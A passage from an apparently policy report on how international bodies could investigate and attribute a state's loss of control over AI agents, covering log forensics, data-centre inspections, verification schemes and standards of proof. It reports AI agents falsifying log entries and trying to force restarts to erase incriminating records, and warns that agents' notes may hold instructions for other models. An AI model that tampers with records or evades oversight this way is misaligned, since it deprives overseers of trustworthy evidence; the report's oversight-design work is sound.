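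Records can also be lost by accident. The software containers in which the agents worked sometimes lost the latest part of the transcript when they restarted. Some agents tried to trigger a restart to get rid of incriminating entries. METR saw no sign that they had succeeded, but a successful attempt could have erased its own record.

Investigators can partly protect themselves against tampered records by relying on records that other organisations hold. To hide an intrusion into a hospital, for example, an AI agent would have to alter the hospital's logs, the cloud company's bills and the network provider's traffic records so that they still agreed. An agent skilled at hacking could do this, but it is much harder than editing one file.

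Copying records early also helps. When OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage. An operator could also send a hash of each day's logs to an outside body. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about the logs' contents, but an agent that altered Monday's log on Thursday could not change the hash the outside body already held. Hashes would not help if an entry was false when the machine wrote it, so operators also need to record activity from outside the machines that agents can reach.

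The tools that read the evidence should be separate from the system that produced it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. An international team should have such a model installed and tested before it needs one. The model should also be unable to act on anything it reads, because agents' notes may contain instructions that another model would follow.

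Using two models from different developers would give a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flags 90 falsified entries, the other flags 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second model has caught 72 of the first one's 90, or 80%, so its own 80 finds suggest a total of about

80 ÷ 0.8 = 100.

Together the models have found 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 entries, which leaves about two undetected. The estimate assumes that the models miss entries for unrelated reasons. Both would miss a very good forgery, so investigators should treat the estimate as a minimum.

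### Managed access to a data centre

State A would have legitimate secrets to protect, including the model's weights and any unrelated military work in the same building. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem in its rules for challenge inspections, in which one member demands an inspection of a site in another. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives these rules in full. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, so the rules are carefully drafted but untested against a government with something to hide.

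Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It may let inspectors see only a given number of buildings, which they choose at random, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, and it may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a breach. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means, such as partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will work and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

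The limit on sample analysis would work well for AI. Inspectors could check the weights without taking them away, by bringing a program that runs on a machine inside A's data centre and reports only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the weights there have the same hash as a copy found on a rented server abroad. They would have to make sure the program read the file the agents use, not a substitute that A had prepared for the visit. A mismatch would not rule out A as the source of the copy, since A could have retrained the model slightly.

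Random selection would also work, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose a hall has 200 racks of servers and four contain something that A is hiding. If inspectors examine 20 racks at random, they have about a 35% chance of picking at least one of the four. If they examine 100, the chance rises to about 94%. Software can move between racks much faster than anyone can move a chemical shell, so the operator would have to freeze the whole hall before the inspectors announced their selection.

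Other rules for chemical weapons inspections would defeat the purpose of an AI investigation. One allows computers to be logged off, which matters little in a chemical plant because the evidence is usually elsewhere. In a data centre, the computers are the evidence, and logging them off might destroy what was in their memory. Another rule lets inspectors examine vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their personal cars. This makes sense for bombs and barrels of chemicals, but an employee could carry out a model on a small storage device.

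The timetable is far too slow as well. The host may take up to 36 hours to bring inspectors to the site and then argue about its boundary for up to 72 more, so they may wait

36 + 72 = 108 hours

after arriving in the country before they get in. The whole attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. An AI version of these rules could still allow time to negotiate over rooms and equipment, provided that the operator had to preserve its logs as soon as the request arrived.

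Managed access would be easier if governments kept military and civilian computing separate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, because inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets. If State A's ministry runs its agents on military servers, inspectors will have to rely much more on indirect demonstrations, and State A can more easily keep them from anything important.

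### Schemes for verifying AI agreements

Researchers have already worked out how states might check one another's compliance with AI agreements. The most detailed scheme comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review. They divide the problem into checking that a state has accurately declared its uses of AI chips and checking that it has no undeclared uses. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide assurance without the others.

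| Layer | How it would work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but states could get round them without further research |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Needs development |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total activity, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Needs development |
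| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies between accounts | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Exists, but outsiders find it hard to check |

The verification layers that need no new technology depend on people. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of these layers unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The layers that could provide detailed technical evidence are mostly unbuilt. Governments would also have to trust the devices these layers use, since a network tap that can verify what a data centre is doing could also be used to steal its secrets.

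The scheme has a more basic limitation in State A's case. It covers large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. This is a sensible threshold for checking who is training a major new model, but running a copy takes far less. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2,000 gigabytes, so on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory they would need

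2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips.

Working memory increases the number of chips needed, and newer chips reduce it because they hold more, but the total stays far below thousands. A fully working six-layer system could account for all of A's large data centres and still miss a few escaped agents running on a rented server rack.

Krawec asks which of the tools nuclear inspectors already use would work for AI. She examines 24 tools across three streams of information (from the state, from the inspectors' own work and from elsewhere) and discusses three of the tools in detail. She rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version gathers new items twice a day, and analysts spend between a few minutes and an hour a day checking them. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as medium because it depends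 on their willingness, and mandatory inventories of the hardware in each data centre as low because no international body has the power to demand them.

The tools rated most feasible are generally the ones an investigator in State A would find least useful. A public database could help date the first signs of trouble and identify which companies operate in A, but nobody is likely to post the agents' instructions online. A hardware inventory would show inspectors where to look, but it would take the longest to obtain. Krawec is right that comparing separate streams of information makes each more reliable, and investigators could do this today without her more ambitious tools.

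*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats routine inspections of data centres as a long-term goal, and notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. During the Cold War, when the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its soil, the superpowers used satellites, seismographs and intelligence to check early arms control agreements. Those methods suited missile silos, which are large and fixed. Investigators of an AI incident in the next few years would probably have to rely on victims' logs, cloud records, interviews and whatever the operator agreed to show them.

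### Who would do the work

An investigation would need several kinds of specialist, and few of them work for international organisations:

- **Machine-learning researchers** would rerun the model, design the halt tests and judge whether training could have produced the behaviour. Most people with experience of the largest models work for a small number of companies, mainly American and Chinese. A few work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute or for nonprofits such as METR.
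- **Digital forensics specialists** would preserve and compare logs. Security companies, police forces and intelligence agencies employ most of them.
- **Data-centre engineers** would check that a hall had really lost power or its outside connections. They work mainly for cloud companies and their suppliers.
- **Intelligence analysts** would assess satellite images and tips, and look for signs of a covert operation. Most work for governments.
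- **Lawyers** would negotiate access, protect personal data and witnesses, and keep the findings within the mandate. They are the easiest to recruit, because UN inquiries have used them for decades.

Almost everyone on this list therefore has an employer with an interest in the result. A researcher from the company that trained State A's model may lose money if the finding is bad for the company, and one from a competitor may gain. Someone who hopes to join either company has a similar but milder conflict of interest. Government analysts may face pressure to support their ministry's position and may be unable to tell colleagues how they know something.

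Outside firms do not automatically solve this. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, and OpenAI's report lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. CrowdStrike may have done excellent work, but a firm in that position reports to its client, which normally decides what to publish. METR had no such client, but it depended on the companies for access.

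The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes citizens of both the requesting state and the inspected state from a challenge inspection team. In an AI investigation, the same rule would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it could also remove most of the expertise. If State A and its rival were the United States and China, the rule would bar citizens of the two countries with most of the leading developers. It would also admit a citizen of a third country who worked for the company under investigation. An AI body would do better to exclude people based on their employer and shareholdings as well as their nationality, and to let the excluded experts explain the technology as witnesses but not help decide the findings.

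An AI investigation body could also avoid depending on a single forensic team. The OPCW sends samples to a network of outside laboratories, which must take regular proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). An AI body could approve forensic teams in several countries in the same way. Each year it would send them transcripts with planted false entries and gaps, and drop any team that missed too many. In a real case, two approved teams could analyse the same records separately, and the body could publish any disagreement.

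## How much proof is enough

Suppose two forensic teams have compared the hospital's logs with the records State A handed over, and both think it more likely than not that A has lost control of its agents. An investigating body's standard of proof determines whether it may publish that as a finding. A low standard would sometimes lead it to accuse a government that was in full control, while a very high one would often leave it with nothing to report as the disruption continued.

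### What each standard lets a body claim

UN commissions mostly use one of the lower standards of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", but a standard's name is a rough guide at best to how much proof a commission required. According to OHCHR, the 2011 commission on Libya used the balance of probabilities and stressed that it was not looking for evidence that would support a criminal conviction. OHCHR lists a 2010 mission on Israel's raid on an aid flotilla under the same standard, but that mission's members wanted to have "felt sure of their conclusions", which is a much higher bar than finding something slightly more likely than not.

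The commission that ruled on claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia required clear and convincing evidence because some of the alleged violations were so grave.

| Standard | What a body could say about State A | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | "A reasonable person would have reason to believe that A has lost control." | Another explanation may be just as likely |
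| Balance of probabilities | "A has more likely than not lost control." | The chance of error may be almost one in two |
| Clear and convincing evidence | "The evidence firmly supports a loss of control, and other explanations are unlikely." | Some real possibility of another explanation |
| Fully conclusive evidence | "A has lost control." | No reasonable doubt |

The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof with an obvious number, anything over 50%. The International Court of Justice has used a confusing range of phrases for the standards it applies, although *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that several of them are different wordings of three underlying standards. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, one of the Court's judges complained that it had failed to identify its standard at all (*Separate Opinion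 of Judge Higgins*, 2003). If judges don't say what standard they required, a losing government cannot tell how far short its evidence fell.

### Corfu Channel and the charge of collusion

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept and found clear. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines there. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, colluded with Yugoslavia to have them laid, or at least known about them.

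Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself. To support its charge that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia, it relied on a naval officer named Kovacic, who said he had seen sailors load mines onto two Yugoslav vessels at the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The International Court of Justice (1949) sent two naval experts to Sibenik to check his account. It decided that what he said he had seen, even if true, did not prove that those ships laid mines off Albania, and it treated what other people had told him as mere allegation. The Court held that a charge "of such exceptional gravity against a State" required more certainty than his evidence provided.

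Britain won on the remaining charge, that Albania had known. The Court said that a government's control of its territory does not prove it knows everything that happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control keeps the victims from collecting direct evidence, so the Court allowed them "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. The Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had worked for at least two hours within sight of Albanian lookout posts. Albania had guarded the channel so closely that in May its forces fired towards British cruisers. When Britain swept the mines in November, Albania protested to the UN about the British ships but did not mention the minefield.

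The legal commentary *Corfu Channel Case* quotes the dissent of Judge Krylov, the Soviet member of the Court: "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities". But the majority required inferences that left "no room for reasonable doubt". Krylov's objection would be strong if the majority had found only that Albania probably knew. The majority accepted a different kind of evidence but demanded the same certainty, and Krylov's real disagreement was about whether this evidence was good enough.

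State A's neighbours would be in much the same position as Britain, with the damage on their side of the border and most of the evidence on the other. The Court said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and cannot avoid this by replying that it doesn't know what happened or who did it. The neighbours could therefore ask A to account for its agents long before they could prove anything.

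### Bosnia and the proof of intent

In 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the Bosnian government brought a case accusing what later became Serbia and Montenegro of genocide. Bosnia wanted the standard of proof to be the balance of probabilities, because it was alleging a breach of a treaty and the case was not criminal. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the International Court of Justice chose a standard much closer to Serbia's. It required fully conclusive evidence that genocide had been committed, and applied the same standard to whether the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

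The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records "overwhelming evidence" of massive killings across Bosnia. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and the judges found conclusive proof of this intent only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. Bosnia had argued that the pattern of atrocities over several years revealed the intent, but the judges replied that a pattern would not count unless it "could only point to the existence of such intent". They did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, but held that Serbia had breached its duties to prevent and punish it.

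The rival's case against State A would probably divide in a similar way. Investigators could prove the disruption with evidence from the hospital and the port. The absence of a human order is much more like genocidal intent, because the best evidence of it is in the accused government's own files. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) observes that the Court applied its "fully conclusive" standard to every element of genocide with little flexibility, even though evidence of intent is hard to obtain.

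Serbia's secrecy made that difficulty worse. It had blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and Bosnia asked the Court to obtain the full text. The judges declined, pointing out that Bosnia had plenty of other material from the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They added that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions from Serbia's refusal, but this did little to help Bosnia. A government has a strong reason to withhold documents if it is allowed to do so while its accuser must provide fully conclusive proof. State A's neighbours would also have no tribunal archive to use instead.

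The standard of proof also affected how much weight the judges gave the tribunal's decisions. They treated findings made after a full trial as highly persuasive, but gave no weight to prosecutors' charges or to arrest warrants issued on reasonable grounds. The case of Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb leader, shows why. In August 2005, halfway through his trial, the tribunal refused to dismiss the genocide charge against him because a court could have convicted him on the prosecution's evidence. Thirteen months later it acquitted him of genocide because the prosecution had not proved his intent.

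An AI investigation that found only "reasonable grounds" would therefore carry little weight if the dispute later reached the Court on a charge this serious. But the evidence it collected might still be useful. The judges relied on the UN Secretary-General's 1999 report about Srebrenica, even though it did not come from a court, because its authors were independent and careful and used a wide range of sources.

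The Court gives particular attention to statements in which a government acknowledges facts that are bad for it, since governments seldom invent those. In an AI case, however, investigators should give no extra weight to an announcement by State A that it could no longer control its agents. The announcement would look like an admission against State A's interest, but a government that had ordered the attack would gain from making it.

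### A worked example

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how an investigator might combine two pieces of evidence about State A, and how much the result depends on assumptions.

In this example, there are three possible explanations: state A has lost control of its AI agents, A's intelligence service sent them, or an outside attacker broke in and is directing them. Before seeing any evidence, the investigator gives loss of control a probability (a "prior") of 0.10 and each of the others 0.45.

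The investigator then learns that the agents have also damaged A's own systems. Runaway agents would have no particular reason to spare their owner, so the chance of seeing this after a loss of control is 0.8. An intelligence service would seldom damage its own country's systems (0.1), and an outside attacker might or might not (0.4). Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching chance and divides by the total:

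(0.10 × 0.8) ÷ (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.4) = 0.08 ÷ 0.305 ≈ 26%.

Loss of control is now more than twice as likely as before, but an outside attacker is still the leading explanation, at 59%.

Next, A hands over its logs, which contain no human instruction to attack. The investigator would expect this nine times in ten after a loss of control, three times in ten after a covert operation, and one time in ten if an intruder had been typing commands:

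(0.08 × 0.9) ÷ (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.045 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.1) = 0.072 ÷ 0.1035 ≈ 70%.

But A kept the logs. If its intelligence service sent the agents, it could also have removed the order from the logs. Clean logs would then be likely even after a covert operation, and raising their probability in that case from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the result to 57%.

| Explanation | Before any evidence | A's own systems also harmed | Logs show no instruction | Same logs, if A could have doctored them |
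|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 26% | 70% | 57% |
| Covert state operation | 45% | 15% | 13% | 29% |
| Outside attacker | 45% | 59% | 17% | 14% |

The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If a covert service did it, for example, the damage to A's own systems would not change the chance that the service also cleaned the logs. This is doubtful, because a service thorough enough to damage its own side as cover would almost certainly delete the order as well. If the chance of clean logs in that case is 0.95, the probability of loss of control falls to 54%. The agents might also have falsified entries, as some of OpenAI's did, which would weaken the logs as evidence for any explanation.

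The priors matter even more. A government friendly to State A might start with a 2% chance of loss of control, and a rival of State A with 30%, each dividing the rest equally between the other two explanations. With the original figures for the evidence, the friendly government would end at 30% and the rival at 90%, though both had reasoned correctly from the same logs. A body that published only its final percentage would invite argument about its prior. It should also publish how strongly each piece of evidence favours one explanation over another, so that governments can see whether they disagree about the evidence or only about the priors.

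The three explanations leave out a malfunction that A's engineers have since contained, which would have produced the same damage and the same clean logs. The 70% is therefore the chance that the agents acted without orders, and the chance that A still cannot stop them is lower. If engineers would have contained half of such malfunctions by now, the chance that A still cannot stop the agents is 35%. Investigators would need the supervised halt tests to distinguish a contained malfunction from an ongoing one.

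A 70% chance that A had lost control would satisfy the balance of probabilities, but nobody would call it fully conclusive. To raise that to 95%, investigators would need another independent piece of evidence about eight times as likely if A had lost control as if it had not. Evidence that A's engineers had privately asked foreign cloud companies for help might come close to that strength.

### How sure to be before acting

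A government can make two mistakes. It can act on a finding that is false, or fail to act on one that is true. Let p be the probability that the finding is true, F the cost of acting if it is false, and M the cost of missing a real loss of control. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The two are equal when

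p = F ÷ (F + M),

and above that threshold it is better to act. If acting on a false finding is four times as costly as missing a true one, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If missing a true one is four times as costly, it is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

Each measure needs its own threshold because mistakes do different amounts of harm. If the port's government offers to send engineers and A turns out to be in control, the offer has wasted some time and perhaps caused offence. If A really has lost control and nobody offers, the disruption may last weeks longer. A threshold of 0.2 or lower seems reasonable for making the offer. Forcing A's data centres offline is very different, since a mistake would cut off services that many people depend on and could start a conflict.

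In the worked example, the port's government should do nothing if the estimated probability of a loss of control is 10%, but should offer help if it is 26%. At 70%, it should still not take a measure with a threshold of 80%. The worry about doctored logs lowers the estimate from 70% to 57%, but the government should still offer help and still not take that measure.

Even a correct decision usually does some harm, as when a data centre is shut down on a true finding. Suppose F is four times M, and the harm from a justified shutdown is half of M. The threshold then rises from 0.8 to 4 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.89. If a justified shutdown would do as much harm as the runaway agents, no amount of certainty makes it worthwhile. This applies to many drastic measures, and a government should compare the two harms before arguing about standards of proof.

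### The case for grading findings, and two objections

These thresholds are the main argument for graded findings. Governments should respond differently at 26% and at 70%, but a body that publishes only what it has proved conclusively would report nothing at either level, and one that publishes everything it has reasonable grounds to believe would give both the same label. Grading lets governments issue warnings and offer help at a lower level of certainty and reserve coercive measures for a higher one. The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria graded its evidence, though it did not always keep to its own scale.

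The investigators should not set the thresholds, because F and M are political judgments. The country with the disrupted hospital will consider a missed loss of control very harmful, while a country that depends on A's cloud services will worry more about a needless shutdown. The two countries can reasonably reach different decisions from the same graded finding.

There is a realistic risk that governments will treat any published finding as licence to act. A minister who wants to strike A's data centres could drop the word "probably", and newspapers could then report that international investigators have blamed A. Both Georgia and Russia quoted the parts of Tagliavini's report that suited them. Withholding the finding would not restrain a government that has already made up its mind, as the United States had over Iraq in 2003. But publishing it could win over hesitant allies, whose reluctance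 might otherwise have held that government back. The law on the use of force would not reliably restrain such a government either. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* concludes that the evidence a state needs to justify self-defence became unclear again after the Court's 2005 judgment on Congo and Uganda.

Investigators can reduce this danger but not eliminate it. Many warnings need not mention State A. To protect itself, a hospital in a fourth country needs to know how the agents get in and what traces they leave, and investigators can publish that in a technical warning before anyone has decided whose agents they are. When investigators do mention A in a finding, they should state what they have not established in the same sentence, so that readers can tell if someone quotes only part of it.

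Vague words make misuse easier. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. A range of percentages beside each grade would at least prevent honest misunderstandings.

The first argument for a single high standard is fairness to the accused. Even a "probable" finding could lead to sanctions and drive away investors, and the damage would remain if the finding later proved wrong. Krylov's complaint about condemning states on probabilities applies more directly to a published "probable" than it did to the Corfu Channel judgment. The second argument is that investigators under pressure from powerful governments might refuse to declare something proven but could be talked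 into "probable" as a compromise. With a single high standard, they could answer that the evidence was insufficient.

That last point is the strongest, and it is a good reason to define the grades strictly. But a single high standard can also delay action while harm continues, a problem courts do not usually face. When the Court could not establish who laid the mines in the Corfu Channel, it wrote that the minelayers "remain unknown" and moved on to the next charge. The explosions had happened more than two years earlier. The hospital in State A's case is still under attack, and people will be harmed if nobody acts because the standard has not been met. A single standard also gives A a reason to obstruct the investigation, since A need only withhold enough evidence to keep the investigators from meeting the standard, and can then describe the lack of a finding as an acquittal.

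The Court also varies its standard of proof. It required fully conclusive proof that Serbia was responsible for genocide, but used different wording for the proof it required that Serbia had failed to prevent it. An AI body could similarly set a very high standard for its top grade and for any finding that blames the state, and openly report less certain findings at lower grades.

### Wording the findings

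Four grades would be enough:

- **Confirmed**: at least 95% likely, on evidence from more than one independent source. By the formula, this suits measures that would be about 19 times as costly if the finding were false as a missed loss of control would be.
- **Probable**: more than 50% but less than 95% likely. The body should give a narrower range if it can, because 55% and 90% call for different responses.
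- **Undetermined**: between 5% and 50% likely, or impossible to estimate. The body should explain whether it lacked access or had conflicting evidence. It should also say whether there are reasonable grounds to take the claim seriously, since a warning may be justified at 26%.
- **Refuted**: at most 5% likely, on positive evidence that the claim is false. A failure to prove the claim would not be enough.

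The percentages are judgments, and investigators should not present them as measurements. They are there so that two investigators who use the same word mean roughly the same thing.

The body should grade each element separately. If all five elements were 90% likely and independent of one another, the chance that all were true would be only

0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

In practice the elements are related, so the true figure could be higher. But the claim as a whole cannot be more likely than its least certain element, so the body should never grade it higher than that element.

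| Element | Confirmed | Probable | Undetermined | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised acts occurred | "Intruders disrupted the hospital, port and bank on these dates." | "An intrusion probably stopped the port. A technical fault is less likely." | "The port overwrote its logs, so we cannot tell an intrusion from a fault." | "A technical fault stopped the port." |
| An AI system carried them out | "AI agents running this model carried out the acts." | "AI agents probably carried out the acts. We have not identified the model." | "The traces fit both AI agents and ordinary automated tools." | "People carried out the acts using ordinary software." |
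| No human directed them | "The agents began the attack without human instruction. Independent records show how it arose from a harmless task." | "Probably no human directed the acts. A's logs contain no order, but A could have altered them." | "We found no order, but A did not let us see its intelligence service's records." | "An operator ordered the attack." |
| Those responsible cannot now direct, constrain or stop the system | "On this date, the operator could not stop the agents by either of two methods while we watched." | "The operator probably cannot reliably stop the agents. They stayed active after it announced a shutdown." | "The operator stopped every copy it knew of. We do not know whether there are others." | "On this date, the operator could reliably direct, constrain and stop the agents, and we found no other copies." |
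| The system is tied to State A | "The agents ran in a data centre in A, under a contract with A's ministry." | "The agents probably ran in A. Network routes and payments lead there." | "The trail ends at a rented server in a fourth country." | "The agents ran elsewhere, and nobody in A trained or deployed them." |

The claim that no human directed the acts is very hard to confirm, though one authentic order would refute it. The claim that state A cannot stop its agents is harder to refute than to confirm, because stopping the known agents does not rule out undiscovered copies. A government that was in control might therefore have to accept a grade of "undetermined" for some time, and the attribution body should tell it which tests or records would change that grade.

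Findings about present control go out of date quickly, so they also need an expiry date. Seven days would be a sensible default while the agents are active. If the body has not repeated its tests by then, the grade should revert to "undetermined", so that no government can use a halt test that failed in May to justify acting in June.

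## Who could order and run an investigation, and how fast

Someone has to give investigators a mandate before anyone can grade a finding about State A. For the sarin attack on Ltamenah, this took longer than the investigation. The OPCW's attribution team started work 26 months after the attack and published its report about ten months later.

### Four ways to start an inquiry

The UN Security Council has the strongest powers. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter it can order measures against a threat to international peace, and every member state must carry out its decisions. It could therefore order State A to admit inspectors even if A had never agreed to inspections. In November 2002 the Council demanded "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" in Iraq, and Iraq let the inspectors in. But Iraq had defied earlier resolutions for years and gave way only under the threat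 of an American invasion.

A Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so State A may well hold a veto. But the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, and so give up its veto, when the Council uses its milder powers under Chapter VI, which include the power to investigate. Council members have seldom enforced this rule, and a Chapter VI investigation could not force a state to admit investigators.

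The voting rules also block investigations of weak accusations. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate its claim that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. A rival that wanted an inquiry into State A would also have to persuade countries with no stake in the dispute.

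A treaty can make inspection the default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused government has no right to refuse the inspectors. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no treaty gives anyone the power to inspect AI systems after an incident.

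The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons without the Security Council's permission. The General Assembly assigned this task in a 1987 resolution, which the Council endorsed the following year. Any member state may report an attack, and the Secretary-General can send experts from a roster that governments have nominated. No state can veto an investigation, but the experts need the host state's consent to enter.

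Syria invoked this mechanism in March 2013, when it accused rebels of a chemical attack near Aleppo. Britain and France asked the Secretary-General to examine other alleged attacks too, Syria objected, and the experts reached Damascus only on 18 August, after five months of argument. The sarin attack on Ghouta happened three days later. The experts visited the area within the week and reported on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. They were that quick largely because they were already in Damascus to investigate the earlier allegations.

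The mechanism does not cover AI. The General Assembly could create a similar one for AI through a resolution that no state could veto, but State A could still refuse to let investigators in.

A government can also invite investigators to its own territory. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help, as any member may, and the OPCW's team took its own samples. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, without saying who had made it. Russia, which Britain blamed, could not block the visit, but the visit did not give investigators access to Russian laboratories.

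| Route | Legal basis | Who can block it | Does it compel entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council decision | UN Charter, Chapter VII | Any permanent member, or any seven members that withhold their votes | Yes, in law |
| Treaty body's vote | The treaty, for states that have joined | Enough members under the treaty's voting rule | Yes, if the treaty provides for compulsory inspection |
| Secretary-General's mechanism | General Assembly resolution of 1987 | The host, by refusing entry | No |
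| Invitation | The inviting state's consent | Nobody outside that state | No, it opens only the inviting state's own sites |

The governments of the countries where the hospital, port and bank are located could invite investigators on the first day of the disruption. The team could then examine the victims' disks and traffic records while diplomats argued about access to State A.

### The cyber attribution body that nobody built

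Governments and companies have already debated much of this for ordinary cyberattacks. In 2014 a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed an international council to attribute attacks by states and settle the resulting disputes. In 2016 Microsoft published a plan for an intergovernmental body modelled on the IAEA, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. Microsoft then paid the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to study the idea.

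RAND disagreed with its sponsor about who should belong to an attribution body. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would include no governments and would not punish anyone. It would have 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research institutes. A small team would do the forensic work on each case, and the other members would look for flaws in its conclusions. Members would analyse the evidence separately before seeking agreement, and they would publish any dissent along with their degree of confidence.

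Only a victim could request an investigation. The consortium would decide who counts as a victim, so the hospital in State A's case might be able to apply without waiting for its government. The consortium would also choose which requests to accept. Davis and colleagues suggest letting a minority of members open a case, as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can. In the Security Council, by contrast, one permanent member can block an inquiry that the other fourteen members want.

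RAND gave three reasons for keeping governments out of the consortium: governments often will not show the evidence behind their accusations, they accuse others for political purposes, and they would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking. Companies can also have government ties. Davis and colleagues noted that the CIA's investment fund had helped finance the American firm FireEye, and that critics had accused the Russian firm Kaspersky of overlooking Russian attacks. Davis and colleagues hoped that a wide enough mix of members would prevent any one government from controlling the result.

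A reader commenting on the Internet Governance Project's account of the study called it naive to exclude governments. The reader argued that investigators need subpoenas to get evidence from unwilling people and perjury penalties to deter lies, and that only states can provide these. Another reader noted that Microsoft had since come to favour a non-governmental body.

The lack of subpoena power is a serious problem in an AI case. A consortium could examine the hospital's disks because the hospital wants it to, but the evidence on whether State A can stop its agents is in A's data centres. Including governments would not by itself solve this, since an international body has no subpoena power in A unless A or the Security Council grants it.

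Secret intelligence raises a similar difficulty. John Davis, RAND's lead author, told CyberScoop that in some cases a confident attribution would be impossible without it. The consortium could accept information that governments volunteered, or announce that a case needed intelligence it did not have. In State A's case, this gap would affect the most important question, which is whether the agents were acting on their own. An intercepted order from A's intelligence service might be the only proof that they were not. The IAEA's practice of accepting tips and testing them seems better suited to AI than a ban on government members, which would make governments less willing to share what they know.

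An attacker can also leave a false trail. In 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, and investigators later linked the attack to Russia. Before the 2018 Winter Olympics, the hackers who wrote the Olympic Destroyer malware copied a hidden marker into it from North Korean code. Kaspersky's analysts noticed that the marker did not match the rest of the program, and the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack. Davis and colleagues recommend giving less weight to clues that are easy to fake. In an AI case, these would include the model itself, if anyone can download it, and the language of the agents' notes. A rival could rent servers in State A, run a model released by one of A's companies, and then accuse A of losing control.

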